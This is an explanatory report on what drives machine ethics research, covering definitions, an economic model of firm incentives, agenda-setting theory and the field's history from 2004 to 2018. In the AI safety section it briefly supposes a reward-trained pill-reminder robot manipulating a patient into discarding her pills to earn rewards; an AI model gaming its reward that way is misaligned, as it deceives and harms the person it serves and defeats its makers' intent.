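# Incentives for machine ethics research: how far failures and regulation drive it

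## What machine ethics is, and the claim that harm drives it

Machine ethics is research on building machines whose own decisions take account of ethical considerations. It spans computer science and moral philosophy. Some researchers write essays on what a machine ought to do, and others write the software. The field is young; in *Machine Ethics* (2019), Winfield, Michael and colleagues wrote that its earliest works were less than twenty years old.

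One explanation of the history of machine ethics is that researchers and companies leave its problems alone while these problems seem dull or distant, and start working on them once somebody gets hurt or a government threatens to act. This sounds plausible, but so would the same claim about almost any kind of safety work. Testing it requires deciding what counts as machine ethics and what counts as working on it.

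### Three fields and one pill-reminder robot

In *Machine Ethics* (2011), Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson describe a demonstration video of a simple reminder robot. The robot asks a patient whether she has taken her medicine, asks to see the empty pillbox, and then lectures her on why the medicine matters. A relative watches her over the internet, and nothing in the video suggests that the patient knows.

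AI ethics is the wider study of how people should build and use AI, and of the harms it does to people and groups. It treats this robot as a tool and holds people responsible for behaving well, so the questions would be whether the family may watch her without her agreement, and whether a company should sell a device that makes it so easy.

Machine ethics aims to have the robot itself make ethical decisions. For example, a robot that has reminded a competent adult once must decide whether to remind her again or accept that she has made up her mind. The Andersons compare an ordinary vacuum cleaner, which a person steers round the room, with a Roomba, which moves around by itself. A person steering a machine can make the ethical decisions, but nobody can do that for a machine that works alone without giving up the benefit of its working alone.

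AI safety is research on keeping capable AI systems from causing serious harm through misaligned goals, misuse or loss of control. If the makers of a more capable version of the robot reward it for every empty pillbox it sees, it might learn to persuade the patient to tip her pills down the sink. The robot would then be pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, rather than facing a moral dilemma.

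The boundaries between machine ethics, AI ethics and AI safety are unclear. Winfield and colleagues treat machine ethics as a branch of AI ethics, much smaller than the branch concerned with the conduct of human developers and operators. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety also disagree about priorities. According to Public Seminar (2024), most AI ethics researchers care more about near-term risks to jobs, rights and fairness, and a focus on the far future distracts from those risks. Machine ethics covers both near-term and far-future concerns, since its machines range from today's care robots to hypothetical ones far more intelligent than people. Training a chatbot to judge which requests to refuse is arguably machine ethics too, though the people who do it may well call it AI safety.

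Anyone who counts papers by their labels will get a different history of the field depending on which names they search for. For *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched for "machine ethics", "artificial morality", "roboethics" and several other names, but left out "Friendly AI" because they took it to cover only theoretical work.

### Implicit, explicit and full ethical agents

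The usual way to sort ethical machines comes from the philosopher James Moor. In Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) the weakest kind is the ethical impact agent, which is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The three kinds above it matter more:

- **Implicit ethical agents** have ethical considerations in their design. A cash machine gives out the right amount of money and often limits daily withdrawals; a plane warns its pilots when the ground is near. The designers did the ethical thinking beforehand.
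- **Explicit ethical agents** process ethical information about many situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict.
- **Full ethical agents** do this and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are Moor's prime example.

Moor recommended that the field aim for explicit agents, because full agents were too ambitious a target, at least for the time being, and implicit agents were not ambitious enough. The Andersons imagine an explicit agent as a care-home robot that hands the television remote to one resident and tells the other that this is fair because she watched her own programme the day before. They had already built a robot that used an ethical principle to decide how often to remind a patient about medicine, though it had only a few options to choose from. Moor's scheme is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) asks how well it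 holds up beside the European Union's AI Act.

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, offer a better way to draw it, by asking how hard an ethical problem the machine itself has to solve. They imagine a system that watches patients through a camera, infers their blood sugar, and offers insulin when the level reaches a threshold. Its factual problem is hard, but its ethical problem is trivial because it applies one unambiguous rule. A health-care robot that must infer when a patient's health should outweigh her autonomy faces a hard ethical problem.

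Cave and colleagues also distinguish machines that behave acceptably from machines that reason about ethics, since "ethical machine" can mean either. A car with a seatbelt can behave acceptably without reasoning about ethics. Machine ethics, in their narrower sense, is the attempt to make machines behave acceptably by having them reason about ethics.

Whether implicit agents count affects how neglected the field looks. The literature on explicit agents is tiny, so neglect looks obvious if only they count. If implicit agents count too, every engineer who fitted a ground-warning device to a plane was doing machine ethics, and the claim of neglect looks absurd. Winfield and colleagues include both kinds, while Tolmeijer and colleagues include only systems explicitly sensitive to ethical variables. The narrower reading fits the definition better, because a seatbelt makes no decisions.

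### Ways of building an artificial moral agent

An artificial moral agent is a machine designed to make decisions by moral standards, whether or not it is truly a moral being. In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit set aside the question of true moral agency and saw the engineering task as getting machines to act as if they were moral agents. Their earlier paper, *Artificial morality* (2005), classified the methods for doing this, and the field still uses its labels.

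In the top-down approach, builders start from rules or an ethical theory and program the machine to apply them. Wallach's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009) gives the Ten Commandments, the utilitarian maxim and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as examples. Such rules can be hard to apply to particular cases. Asimov's robots must obey humans, but they cannot obey two humans who give conflicting orders. A utilitarian machine must add up the benefits of each action, which requires extensive knowledge of the world, human psychology and the action's consequences.

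In the bottom-up approach, a machine learns moral behavior by trying actions and being rewarded for the praiseworthy ones, rather than by following moral rules written by its builder. Wallach complained that the learning algorithms of 2009 fell far short of a small child, which was fair then but is much less so now. Allen and colleagues noted that moral upbringing is unreliable even with human children, so it is hard to say how far anyone could rely on it with machines. This concern has held up better than Wallach's.

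Hybrid approaches combine the two, and Wallach expected builders to need both, along with something like emotion and social skill. The categories can overlap. Cave and colleagues classify the Andersons' health-care work as bottom-up because the machine infers its rule from examples, but it could equally be called hybrid because the duties it balances were there from the start.

### The claim in four parts

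The claim about harm bundles together several statements, and some could be true while others are false:

1. The problems of machine ethics do not interest researchers.
2. The problems seem too distant to be worth working on yet.
3. Those who would pay for the work gain too little from it.
4. Failures and regulation change this.

In this report, a failure is a publicly known event in which a technology harmed people or broke limits set for it. Regulation means pressure from laws, official inquiries or funding conditions, whether in force or credibly threatened.

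Nobody seems to have argued for all four statements together, so they form a hypothesis rather than any author's position. The closest argument is in *Artificial intelligence* (2016), an article by the AI researcher Vincent Conitzer in the magazine Prospect. Conitzer explains why most AI researchers were unconcerned by warnings about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). Early AI researchers had promised too much, and the field lost funding and reputation as a result. Researchers became cautious and worked where they could make progress and win their peers' respect, typically by finding a better algorithm for an established problem. They avoided speculating about the distant future.

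This covers interest and distance quite well, but for a different subject. Conitzer's article suggests the opposite about machine ethics itself. It identifies ethical decisions by ordinary AI, such as a self-driving car's choice between killing one person and crashing into many, as an area where researchers could make progress immediately. Conitzer had a grant to work on it.

"Uninteresting" can also mean either boring or unlikely to yield results. Drew McDermott, in *What Matters to a Machine?* (2011), saw a "flurry of activity" in machine ethics and suspected that the fascination of the phrase might explain it. He thought that automating ethical behaviour would require "solving all of AI", and that even this might not be enough. So a researcher might find the subject fascinating but avoid it because it offers no progress to publish. Allen and colleagues describe an attitude closer to boredom,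 in which an engineer may see ethics as just another set of constraints on a program. Neither researcher writes a paper on machine ethics, so the two look the same from outside, but only the first would take up the subject if the problem became easier.

The founders responded early to the objection that machine ethics was too distant a concern. Allen and colleagues asked in their opening paragraphs whether it was too soon for machine ethics, and answered no, pointing to the driverless trains already running in London, Paris and Copenhagen. The Andersons called concern about even their reminder robot "overdue", and quoted a warning from Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering that companies were developing smart homes largely without ethical research. If the Academy was right, distance cannot fully explain the lack of ethical research, because smart homes were close and still received little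 of it.

A rival hypothesis reverses the effect of distance. *Robot ethics returns*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that people should find robot ethics most interesting while robots are still far off. It draws on construal level theory, a psychological theory that people think about faraway things more abstractly and more in terms of ideals, and ethics is abstract and full of ideals. Once robots are everywhere, the post predicts, there will be as little demand for robot ethicists as there is for washing-machine ethicists. The post acknowledges that some evidence conflicts with the theory and that the supposed excess of interest might be a sampling error. Still, the two hypotheses can be tested against each other because they disagree about which way research should move as the machines arrive.

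A reader replied to the post that washing-machine ethics is in demand, and that engineering degrees teach it while regulations and certification bodies enforce it. This complicates the test, because if robots go the same way, research under the name of machine ethics could shrink while more and more people do the work under another name.

The field's founders were optimistic about its commercial effects. Allen and colleagues argued that moral decision-making would not hinder industry, because it would let companies deploy machines in places that would otherwise be too risky. Wallach predicted new markets. If they were right, companies had a reason to pay for the work even without an accident or a law, and the third statement is false. If companies paid nothing until something went wrong, that would be only weak evidence for the statement, since they may have had no machines that needed ethics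 before then.

### What would count against it

The claim that harm drives machine ethics research would be weaker if substantial research came before any harm, or if harm occurred and no research followed, though both are harder to establish than they sound.

In judging whether work in machine ethics came "before any harm", a failure should count only if it is of a kind that the research could plausibly address. Industrial robots had already injured and killed people by 2006, as Allen and colleagues mention, so if every injury counted, no work in machine ethics came before harm. But a robot that repeats the same movement and crushes someone has not made a bad moral decision, and better moral reasoning would not have helped.

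Threatened regulation also makes the claim hard to test. It is reasonable to say that researchers who start work because they expect a law are responding to pressure, even if nobody has been hurt. But a defender of the claim could find some possible law behind every early paper, and then no evidence could count against it. A threat should therefore count only if the people concerned knew about it and took it seriously at the time.

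The word "substantial" also needs care. The claim worth testing is that most researchers and nearly all companies wait for outside pressure before working on machine ethics. A handful of philosophers who start early for their own reasons would not refute that claim, only the stronger one that nobody works on machine ethics without such pressure.

Work that follows a failure may not be a result of it. As AI systems become more capable and more common, they cause more accidents and attract more researchers, so both would increase even if no researcher ever read about an accident. Comparing people affected by a failure or a new rule with similar people who were not affected gives better evidence.

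A claim that failures drive machine ethics also has to specify which outcome they affect: public attention, funding, published research or changes to products. One of these can grow without the others. By Winfield and colleagues' account, the ethics of robots and AI had grown from a niche concern into an international debate. Seven sets of ethical principles for AI appeared in 2017 alone, and more than twenty countries and groupings announced national AI initiatives after Canada did so early that year. Yet Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in constrained laboratory settings and far from practical use.

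The apparent amount of published research also depends on how it is counted. Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, got 706 results, and kept 37; following up references and other work by the same authors brought the total to 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. That is nearly ten times the count of Winfield and colleagues a year earlier, though the field had not grown tenfold. Tolmeijer and colleagues included software as well as robots, and also paper designs described in enough detail to build.

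Products can also change without any research, as when a company switches off a feature after an accident. And a company can respond without changing its research or its products. If it sets up an ethics board after a scandal, its machines may go on making decisions as before. Public Seminar's essay, discussing an ethics board at Google, says that a main function of such boards is to avoid legal liability and to reassure the public, customers and investors.

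## Theory: why researchers and firms might put the work off

A company can neglect machine ethics for ordinary financial reasons. The research costs money now, while most of the harm it prevents would happen later and to other people. A short formula shows how much the delay and the fact that others bear the harm weaken the company's incentive to fund the research, and where a failure or a new law would change that incentive.

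### When the research pays for a firm

Suppose a firm sells a robot that may one day make a bad decision and hurt people, and the firm could pay for research that would make this less likely. On purely financial grounds, it should fund the research if

r × p × L × s × d > c

where

- r is the share of the risk that the research would remove
- p is the chance of the harm
- L is the size of the loss
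- s is the share of the loss that the firm itself would bear
- d is a discount for delay, which is 1 for harm today and smaller for harm further off
- c is the cost of the research.

Suppose the research costs $2 million and would immediately halve a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss. On average it prevents $5 million of harm (50% × 1% × $1 billion), so society gains more than the research costs. But a firm that would bear only 10% of the loss gains $0.5 million on average, a quarter of the cost, so it declines to fund the research.

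Now suppose a rival's robot kills somebody, and the firm raises its estimate of the chance of harm from 1% to 5%. Its gain from the research rises to $2.5 million, so it funds the work. A law can have the same effect without a death. If the estimate stays at 1% but the law makes the firm bear 50% of the loss, the gain is again $2.5 million.

Firms have less reason to do the research when the harm is far off. If the harm is 20 years away and the firm discounts the future at 5% a year, d is about 0.38. Even a firm that would bear the whole loss then gains only about $1.9 million, so it declines to do the research. The margin is small, and at a discount rate of 4% the same firm would go ahead. In this example, the delay discourages the research less than the fact that other people bear most of the loss.

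These figures are invented, and a real firm would struggle to estimate its own, especially the chance of a harm that has never happened. The formula is still useful because its terms multiply, so one term near zero can cancel out large values in the others. A firm that expects to bear none of the loss has no financial reason to act, however many people its robots hurt. Neither does a firm that expects the research to fail, and Drew McDermott's doubts about automating ethics are one reason to expect that. The formula leaves out boredom because a firm can pay people to do dull work.

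American law has a similar formula. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident times the resulting loss to society. Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, argues that firms will design robots to make a similar calculation, but counting only the costs the firms themselves can expect to pay.

### Who bears the loss

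An externality is a cost or benefit that market prices leave out, such as pollution. Under the "invisible hand" theorem, idealized markets distribute existing resources efficiently, but the theorem does not extend to new technology. Economic theory therefore gives no reason to expect a free market to produce the inventions that society most needs, as Korinek (2019) points out in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Machine ethics involves both external costs and external benefits, because strangers may suffer the harm a machine causes and rivals can read published research without paying for it.

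The law determines much of what a firm has to pay, and Casey shows how arbitrary the result can be, since a manufacturer may have its cars act differently in two morally identical cases. Suppose five teenagers run into the road after a ball, and a driverless car must either hit them or swerve and overturn, injuring its passenger. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for any injury its car causes, whoever was at fault. Paying one victim is cheaper than paying five, so a profit-maximizing manufacturer has the car swerve. Other places excuse the manufacturer if the victims' own carelessness contributed to the accident. The same manufacturer would owe the teenagers nothing there, so it would have the car hit them.

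This is a problem for the idea that regulation drives machine ethics, because the manufacturer in Casey's argument studies what it would have to pay and may never study what the car ought to do. Casey gives the real example of Tesla's Autopilot, whose speed on some roads closely follows the legal limit. Every choice of speed changes the risk to passengers and bystanders, yet nobody expects Tesla to commission a philosophical study of the morally right speed for each road. A precise rule can settle an ethical question for engineers without any research, while a vaguer duty, such as taking reasonable care, leaves them more to find out.

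Casey assumes that firms maximize profit, though he acknowledges in a footnote that insurance, media backlash and incompetence complicate this assumption. He thinks these factors have only a marginal effect, but he has no data on how robotics firms actually make decisions.

A firm may also know about a harm and continue to cause it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of tobacco companies, which learned from their own research that cigarettes caused cancer, then kept selling them and funded denial campaigns for decades. It also describes Meta continuing to design addictive features after internal research had linked Instagram to serious harm to teenagers' mental health. In the formula's terms, these companies had good reason to think p was high, but s was too low for that to change what they did. A failure should therefore change a firm's spending only if somebody can make the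 firm pay for it.

Some firms may misjudge what they stand to lose. The philosopher Luciano Floridi defines "ethics shirking" as doing less ethical work where its return is mistakenly perceived to be lower (quoted in Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019, *From What to How*). If such mistakes are common, a failure could prompt research by correcting them, with no change in the law.

### What academics gain

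University researchers seldom pay for the harm or profit from preventing it, so the formula explains little of their behavior. They work largely for recognition. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists give recognition to whoever makes a discovery first, which is why they fight bitterly over priority. On this view, researchers pick problems that they expect to solve before anyone else and that their peers will agree they have solved.

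The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that an established field picks problems its members can assume have solutions. Socially important problems without this assurance may get left out. Researchers who improve an image classifier can report its accuracy on a test that the whole field uses, but they have no such score for a robot that decides when to stop reminding a patient to take pills, since people disagree about when it should stop.

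Career incentives also discourage young computer scientists from working on machine ethics. Hiring committees count publications in places they respect, and a computer scientist who spends three years on the subject might find that colleagues regard the work as philosophy. Philosophers avoid this risk because they can publish on the same subject in philosophy journals. So the early entrants should be mostly philosophers and senior computer scientists with secure jobs.

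The wish to be first can also push people into a neglected field, where nobody has claimed the obvious ideas yet. This would explain why a few researchers enter early, but not why many would follow. For many to join, the field needs shared methods and problems that allow small, publishable advances.

Researchers also need money, and a grant programme can attract people who had never worried about the harm. Grant funding also adds a delay between the event and the research. A funder may invite proposals in response to a failure, but it then has to choose among them, and the winners have to hire people, do the work and publish it. This easily takes two or three years. A burst of papers within weeks of an accident is more likely to be commentary or work already under way.

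### How accidents get onto the agenda

Funders and lawmakers cannot attend to everything, and the size of a problem is a poor guide to what they choose. In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in American public life, with five stages:

1. A bad situation exists and alarms some experts, but the public takes little notice.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that somebody can solve the problem quickly.
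3. People realize how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the institutions and programmes that governments created for it usually survive.

Downs thought conditions were usually far worse in the first stage than when the public became interested. The problems most likely to go through the cycle hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful group, and are not, or are no longer, intrinsically exciting. Machine ethics probably meets the first two criteria. The third is less clear, because people find killer robots exciting, though not the details of a reminder robot.

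Downs based the cycle on his own perception of events. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it by listing 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the share of activity in that decade ranged from 29% for natural resources to 67% for the environment. In the five areas where they compared activity before and after the peak, it averaged 66% higher afterwards. This supports Downs's view that a burst of attention has lasting effects. But the federal government was also growing, which may explain part of the difference, and the study measured changes to government organizations rather than research.

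The political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy, had a different explanation of when policy changes. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) describes his theory, in which problems, policy ideas and politics develop in three largely separate streams. Specialists may work on an idea for years while nobody in power wants it. Then a "policy window" opens, perhaps because a statistic worsens or a disaster occurs. For a short time, advocates, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, can attach their idea to the problem if the political mood is favourable.

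Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for disasters, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland narrowed it to sudden, rare and harmful events that affect a particular place or community and that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. How concentrated the harm is matters more than its total. A plane crash can be a focusing event even though flying is safer than driving, because road deaths happen a few at a time in many places. On this theory, a robot that kills one person on camera should get more attention than software that treats thousands of people unfairly without any visible incident.

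Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, used natural disasters and industrial accidents to show that most of them change which issues dominate the agenda. But attention may not lead to action, or may lead to action that doesn't fit the cause. After the school shooting at Columbine in 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, parents and much else. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, both of which it could legislate.

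Birkland's later paper also shows that the measures adopted after an event often predate it. Many provisions of the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the September 11 attacks, had been on conservatives' wish lists for years. Most of the aviation security measures that followed were already familiar to specialists. Similarly, a failure could bring existing machine ethics research into use without producing much new research, and there would be little to use if nobody had done the early work.

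People sometimes credit an accident with a change that was already in progress. Civilian nuclear power had practically ceased to be an option by 1974, according to research by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones that Birkland cites. Yet many people believe that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused the collapse of the American nuclear industry. The industry even presented the accident as a success, because the safety systems had contained the damage.

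Kingdon's framework is less able to explain long periods in which nothing happens. For these, Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) uses Baumgartner and Jones's idea of a "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who gets to deal with it. For instance, if people agree to treat robot accidents as user error, several could happen without anyone asking for better robots.

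### Why waiting can be costly

One advantage of waiting for a failure is that it shows what needs fixing, but by then the problem may be hard to fix. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this as a dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow", a phrase quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

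The robot firm can fall into the same trap. Suppose it waits until an accident raises its estimate of p to 5% and a law raises s to 50%. The research would now save it $12.5 million, more than the original $2 million cost. But if the firm has sold thousands of robots in the meantime, and refitting them to use the results would cost $20 million, it still declines. Software is often easier to update than hardware, so the trap may be milder for a chatbot, unless other businesses depend on how it works.

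*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs Collingridge's dilemma with the "pacing problem", which is that legal institutions cannot keep up with technology. It notes that many risks of generative AI became clear only after the systems were widely used. If so, regulators will tend to apply pressure only after changes have become expensive.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as hopeless. His remedies included keeping several technical options open and choosing designs that tolerate mistakes. For example, a system of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few huge ones. These remedies do not require predicting the exact harm. The same might be true of early work on machine ethics, since a robot that can explain its decisions and accept corrections would be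 useful in accidents nobody has imagined.

### Other reasons to pay, and a reason to leave

Firms also care about their reputations, sometimes before anything has gone wrong. In October 2016 the Mercedes-Benz executive Christoph von Hugo implied in a magazine interview that the company's future driverless cars would save their occupants even at the cost of pedestrians' lives. No Mercedes had ever made such a choice. Yet, as Casey recounts, the outcry was so large that the company soon claimed the magazine had misquoted him and promised the highest possible safety for all road users. A hypothetical harm can therefore embarrass a large firm. But Mercedes responded with only a statement, and another company might conclude that it should avoid discussing ethics in public.

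One firm's scandal can also hurt the others. Morley and colleagues warn that a single serious AI scandal could stifle innovation. This shared risk gives firms a reason to pay for research jointly, though each would prefer that the others paid.

Customer demand is a better objection to the model, because it adds a benefit that the formula leaves out. The firm in the first example was $1.5 million short of breaking even on the research. If buyers trusted the improved robot enough to bring in more than that in extra profit, the firm would invest without an accident or a law. Korinek compares this with the market for eggs, which will supply eggs from humanely kept hens if enough customers want them. But customers can reward only what they know about, and firms can often hide unethical conduct. A family can see whether a care robot bullies their grandmother, but a rejected applicant cannot see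 how the software ranked everybody else. Demand should therefore give firms much more reason to invest in ethical conduct that buyers can observe than in conduct they can't.

Some people will do the work because they think it is right or find it interesting. Morley and colleagues cite a survey in which 79% of technology workers said they would like practical resources to help them with ethical questions. That shows some goodwill, but wanting help is much easier than giving up a product launch. Korinek is pessimistic about relying on conviction in a market, because whoever has the fewest scruples will take the business that others refuse. This argument is weaker for research than for sales, since a salaried philosopher can write about robot ethics at little cost and without competing against anyone unscrupulous. Conviction and curiosity could well support a little cheap work for decades, but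 building and testing robots costs much more.

Heavier liability can also make a firm abandon a product. Suppose the robot earns $3 million before any payments for harm, and the expected loss is $10 million (1% of $1 billion). A firm bearing 10% of the loss expects to pay $1 million, so it sells the robot unimproved and keeps $2 million. If a law makes it bear half, it expects to pay $5 million, so it would lose $2 million. Spending $2 million on the research would cut the expected payment to $2.5 million, but the firm would still lose $1.5 million, so it drops the robot. The firm would do the research and stay in the market only if the robot earned more than $4.5 million.

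In medical technology, the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have found evidence of both safer inventions and withdrawal. Withdrawing a product prevents the harm but does not advance machine ethics, and it leaves people worse off if the product would have helped more of them than it hurt.

### Where the explanations disagree

Most of these explanations are consistent with more machine ethics research after a serious failure, so an increase alone does not show which is right. They differ more on what would start the work and what would happen next.

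| Explanation | What should start the research | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Firms weigh their own losses | A failure or law that makes a firm expect to pay more | Spending lasts as long as the threat, unless firms leave the market |
| Academics seek recognition | New methods, shared tests or grants | Papers increase after a delay, even if nobody gets hurt |
| Events move public agendas | A sudden, visible, concentrated harm | Attention rises and fades, but activity settles above its old level |
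| Customers want ethical machines | A product that buyers would not otherwise trust | Spending follows sales and favours what buyers can see |
| People care or are curious | No outside event | A small amount of cheap work begins early and continues |

Comparing harms of similar size would help to show whether research follows public attention or liability. A driverless car that kills a pedestrian on video is a better candidate for a focusing event than a hiring program that wrongly rejects thousands of people. If research follows public attention, the car should lead to more research than the hiring program. If it follows liability, the difference should depend on which victims can win in court.

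Firms that respond to expected costs should start spending on machine ethics when they take a new law seriously, even if no failure preceded the law and the public has never heard of it. A well-publicized failure should change little at firms that no victim can sue and no regulator can fine, unless they fear losing sales.

Incentives also depend on the type of work. Liability gives firms a reason to pay for testing, record-keeping and compliance with clear rules, much of which involves no moral reasoning by the machine. Firms that want to sell robots for situations that existing rules don't cover have more reason to build explicit ethical agents, as do researchers who find the problem interesting. If Kingdon was right about policy windows, firms and lawmakers can be expected to respond to a failure mostly with ideas developed before it happened.

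## Founders' accounts and funding records, 2004 to 2018

The founders of machine ethics were not responding to an accident. In 2004 the computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and their colleague Chris Armen presented the paper "Towards Machine Ethics" at a workshop on how software agents organize themselves. In 2005 they chaired the first symposium on the subject, for AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers. In 2006 a magazine for AI researchers published a special issue on machine ethics, which included "Why Machine Ethics?" by Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva Smit.

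A few people had raised the question earlier. Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, asked how robots should behave once they could roam freely, and what their top-level instructions should be. But no organized field formed around the question until the mid-2000s.

AAAI (2005) lists nineteen papers from the symposium. Their titles mention Asimov's laws, utilitarian robots, formal logic and the legal status of machines, but no accidents. Wallach (2007) writes in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* that only three of the presentations had anything to do with working systems, and that those were "pretty primitive".

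One of the three was MedEthEx, by the Andersons and Armen. It dealt with a single dilemma, in which a patient refuses the treatment the doctor considers best and the doctor must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program weighed three ethical duties, which gave 18 possible cases. It worked out a rule from four training cases, and the rule covered the other 14. Wallach liked the program but called its ethical universe "very confined".

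### A subject that looked like science fiction

In *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), an interview with the Andersons, Michael Anderson recalled that most people thought machine ethics belonged to science fiction and would stay there for the foreseeable future. The Andersons therefore limited their work to immediate, practical problems, hoping to convince at least some scientists that machine ethics was needed.

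Writing from the time supports founders' memories of early resistance, although they have a motive to remember it because it makes their persistence look better. In 2006 Allen and colleagues used a separate section to ask whether they were crossing the line into science fiction, and assured readers that they were not futurists. When Wallach spoke about moral machines at the Singularity Summit, a conference on superhuman AI, the bioethics site BioEdge covered the talk in *Is Your Toaster a Moral Agent?* The article joked that adventurous minds were "pole-vaulting ahead" while everyone else was still struggling with the ethics of human patients.

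The symposium's organizers may have been wary of other people's futuristic work too. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Bill Hibbard complained that they had rejected his paper on superintelligent machines but offered him a poster. He blamed poor reviewing, so the rejection is only weak evidence of a policy against such work.

This evidence supports the second part of the claim, that the problems seemed too distant, at least for the founders' colleagues. The founders responded to the same doubts by choosing nearer problems, and even thinking that success was remote did not deter them. Allen wrote in *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011) that machines capable of following moral principles seemed "as remote today as the word 'robot' is old", yet he had been publishing on artificial moral agents since 2000.

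The reasons the Andersons gave at the time are better evidence of their motives than anything they said later. They gave three in 2007. First, machines that could hurt people were coming. South Korea had recruited more than 30 companies and 1,000 scientists to put a robot in every home by 2010 (a target it missed by a wide margin), and the US Army was developing armed robotic vehicles. Second, public fear of such machines might stop AI research altogether. Third, programming a machine to follow an ethical theory might expose flaws in the theory. The first two reasons concern harm that had not yet happened, while the third would hold even if robots never hurt anyone.

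Allen and colleagues called older philosophy of technology "mostly reactive" and said newer philosophers were more proactive because they tried to make engineers aware of the values in their designs. Allen and colleagues considered machine ethics a further step in the same direction.

"Proactive" is fair if it means ahead of a disaster, but less so if it means ahead of the technology. Their main example was the driverless train. They opened with the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In it, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the driver steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. A computer driving a train might face a similar choice. But London had first tested driverless trains in April 1964, 42 years before the paper. The only mishap the paper described in detail happened to Allen, whose credit card was blocked until he telephoned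 because the company's computer had flagged a fuel purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home as suspicious.

### The disaster Wallach expected

Wallach also made the case for machine ethics by warning of disaster. In a lecture in December 2006, he said the world might be "on the cusp of the first crisis" caused by a machine doing something nobody had anticipated. In 2007 he predicted that an autonomous system would cause a disaster within a few years. Wallach and Allen (2008) repeated on their blog that a disaster was "just a matter of time", but gave no deadline.

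The prediction of a disaster is consistent with calling the field proactive, because expecting a disaster is a good reason to start work early. It can also be used to test the claim that harm drives the research, by checking whether the disaster happened and, if so, how it affected the research.

The first incident that might fulfil the prediction came about a month later, in October 2007, when a semi-autonomous cannon belonging to the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. Wallach and Allen cited it as proof that it was already too late to keep dangerous weapons away from computers. The incident fulfils the prediction if the cannon's software made the decision to fire, but not if a mechanical part broke, since a mechanical failure involves no autonomous decision.

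A better candidate is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs were doing much of the buying and selling on the American stock market. cs4fn's *Flash crash*, a computing magazine article, puts the fall at $880 billion in ten minutes. Most of the value soon came back. The crash fits Wallach's timetable, and it involved autonomous software acting in a way its makers had not foreseen, but it killed nobody. It also may not have been the first of its kind, since Wallach had said in his lecture that automated trading worsened the Asian financial crisis of 1997.

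The flash crash does not seem to have encouraged much research in machine ethics. In the same month, Wallach and Allen (2010) used a different disaster, the BP oil spill, to warn about technology. A year later Pimple (2011), who directed a project on the ethics of autonomous information technology, complained that the federal government had failed to remove the risk of another crash, and asked "shall we always wait for disaster". That was a little harsh, because American regulators had introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares within weeks. But these pauses changed the market without requiring trading programs to reason morally, so the regulators did not need research in machine ethics.

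In *A Dangerous Master* (2015), a talk to launch his book of the same name, Wallach said that moral machines had "suddenly become a topic of great interest" because of deep learning, a method of training large neural networks that had begun to produce striking results. In February 2016, before the public knew of any death caused by a driverless car, Shelton (2016) introduced an interview with Wallach by describing a growing number of scientists, policymakers and executives who wanted more thought about machines and morality.

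In a 2018 talk, Wallach said that "not very much" had happened in building artificial moral agents before deep learning, and that only a few projects had received substantial investment. This counts against the idea that failures drive the field, and it comes from a founder who had expected a disaster. It is consistent with a looser version in which fear of harm is enough, because deep learning also alarmed people. Wallach was still predicting trouble in 2015, but his forecast had broadened to an increase in technological crises and tragedies of all kinds over 20 years. A forecast that broad would be hard to disprove, though he said he hoped to be proved wrong.

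Wallach's memory is not a reliable guide to how much work other people did. In the 2018 talk he said that AAAI had held its first workshop on the subject that year, but AAAI had sponsored the 2005 symposium and held a workshop on AI and ethics in 2015. In a later conversation with Allen, published by the Carnegie Council, he said that nobody had seriously tried to build a machine that makes moral judgments until Delphi, a program that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. But Tolmeijer and colleagues had found 48 designs for ethical machines by 2020. Wallach may have had a high standard for "seriously", but his account leaves out what the Andersons had built.

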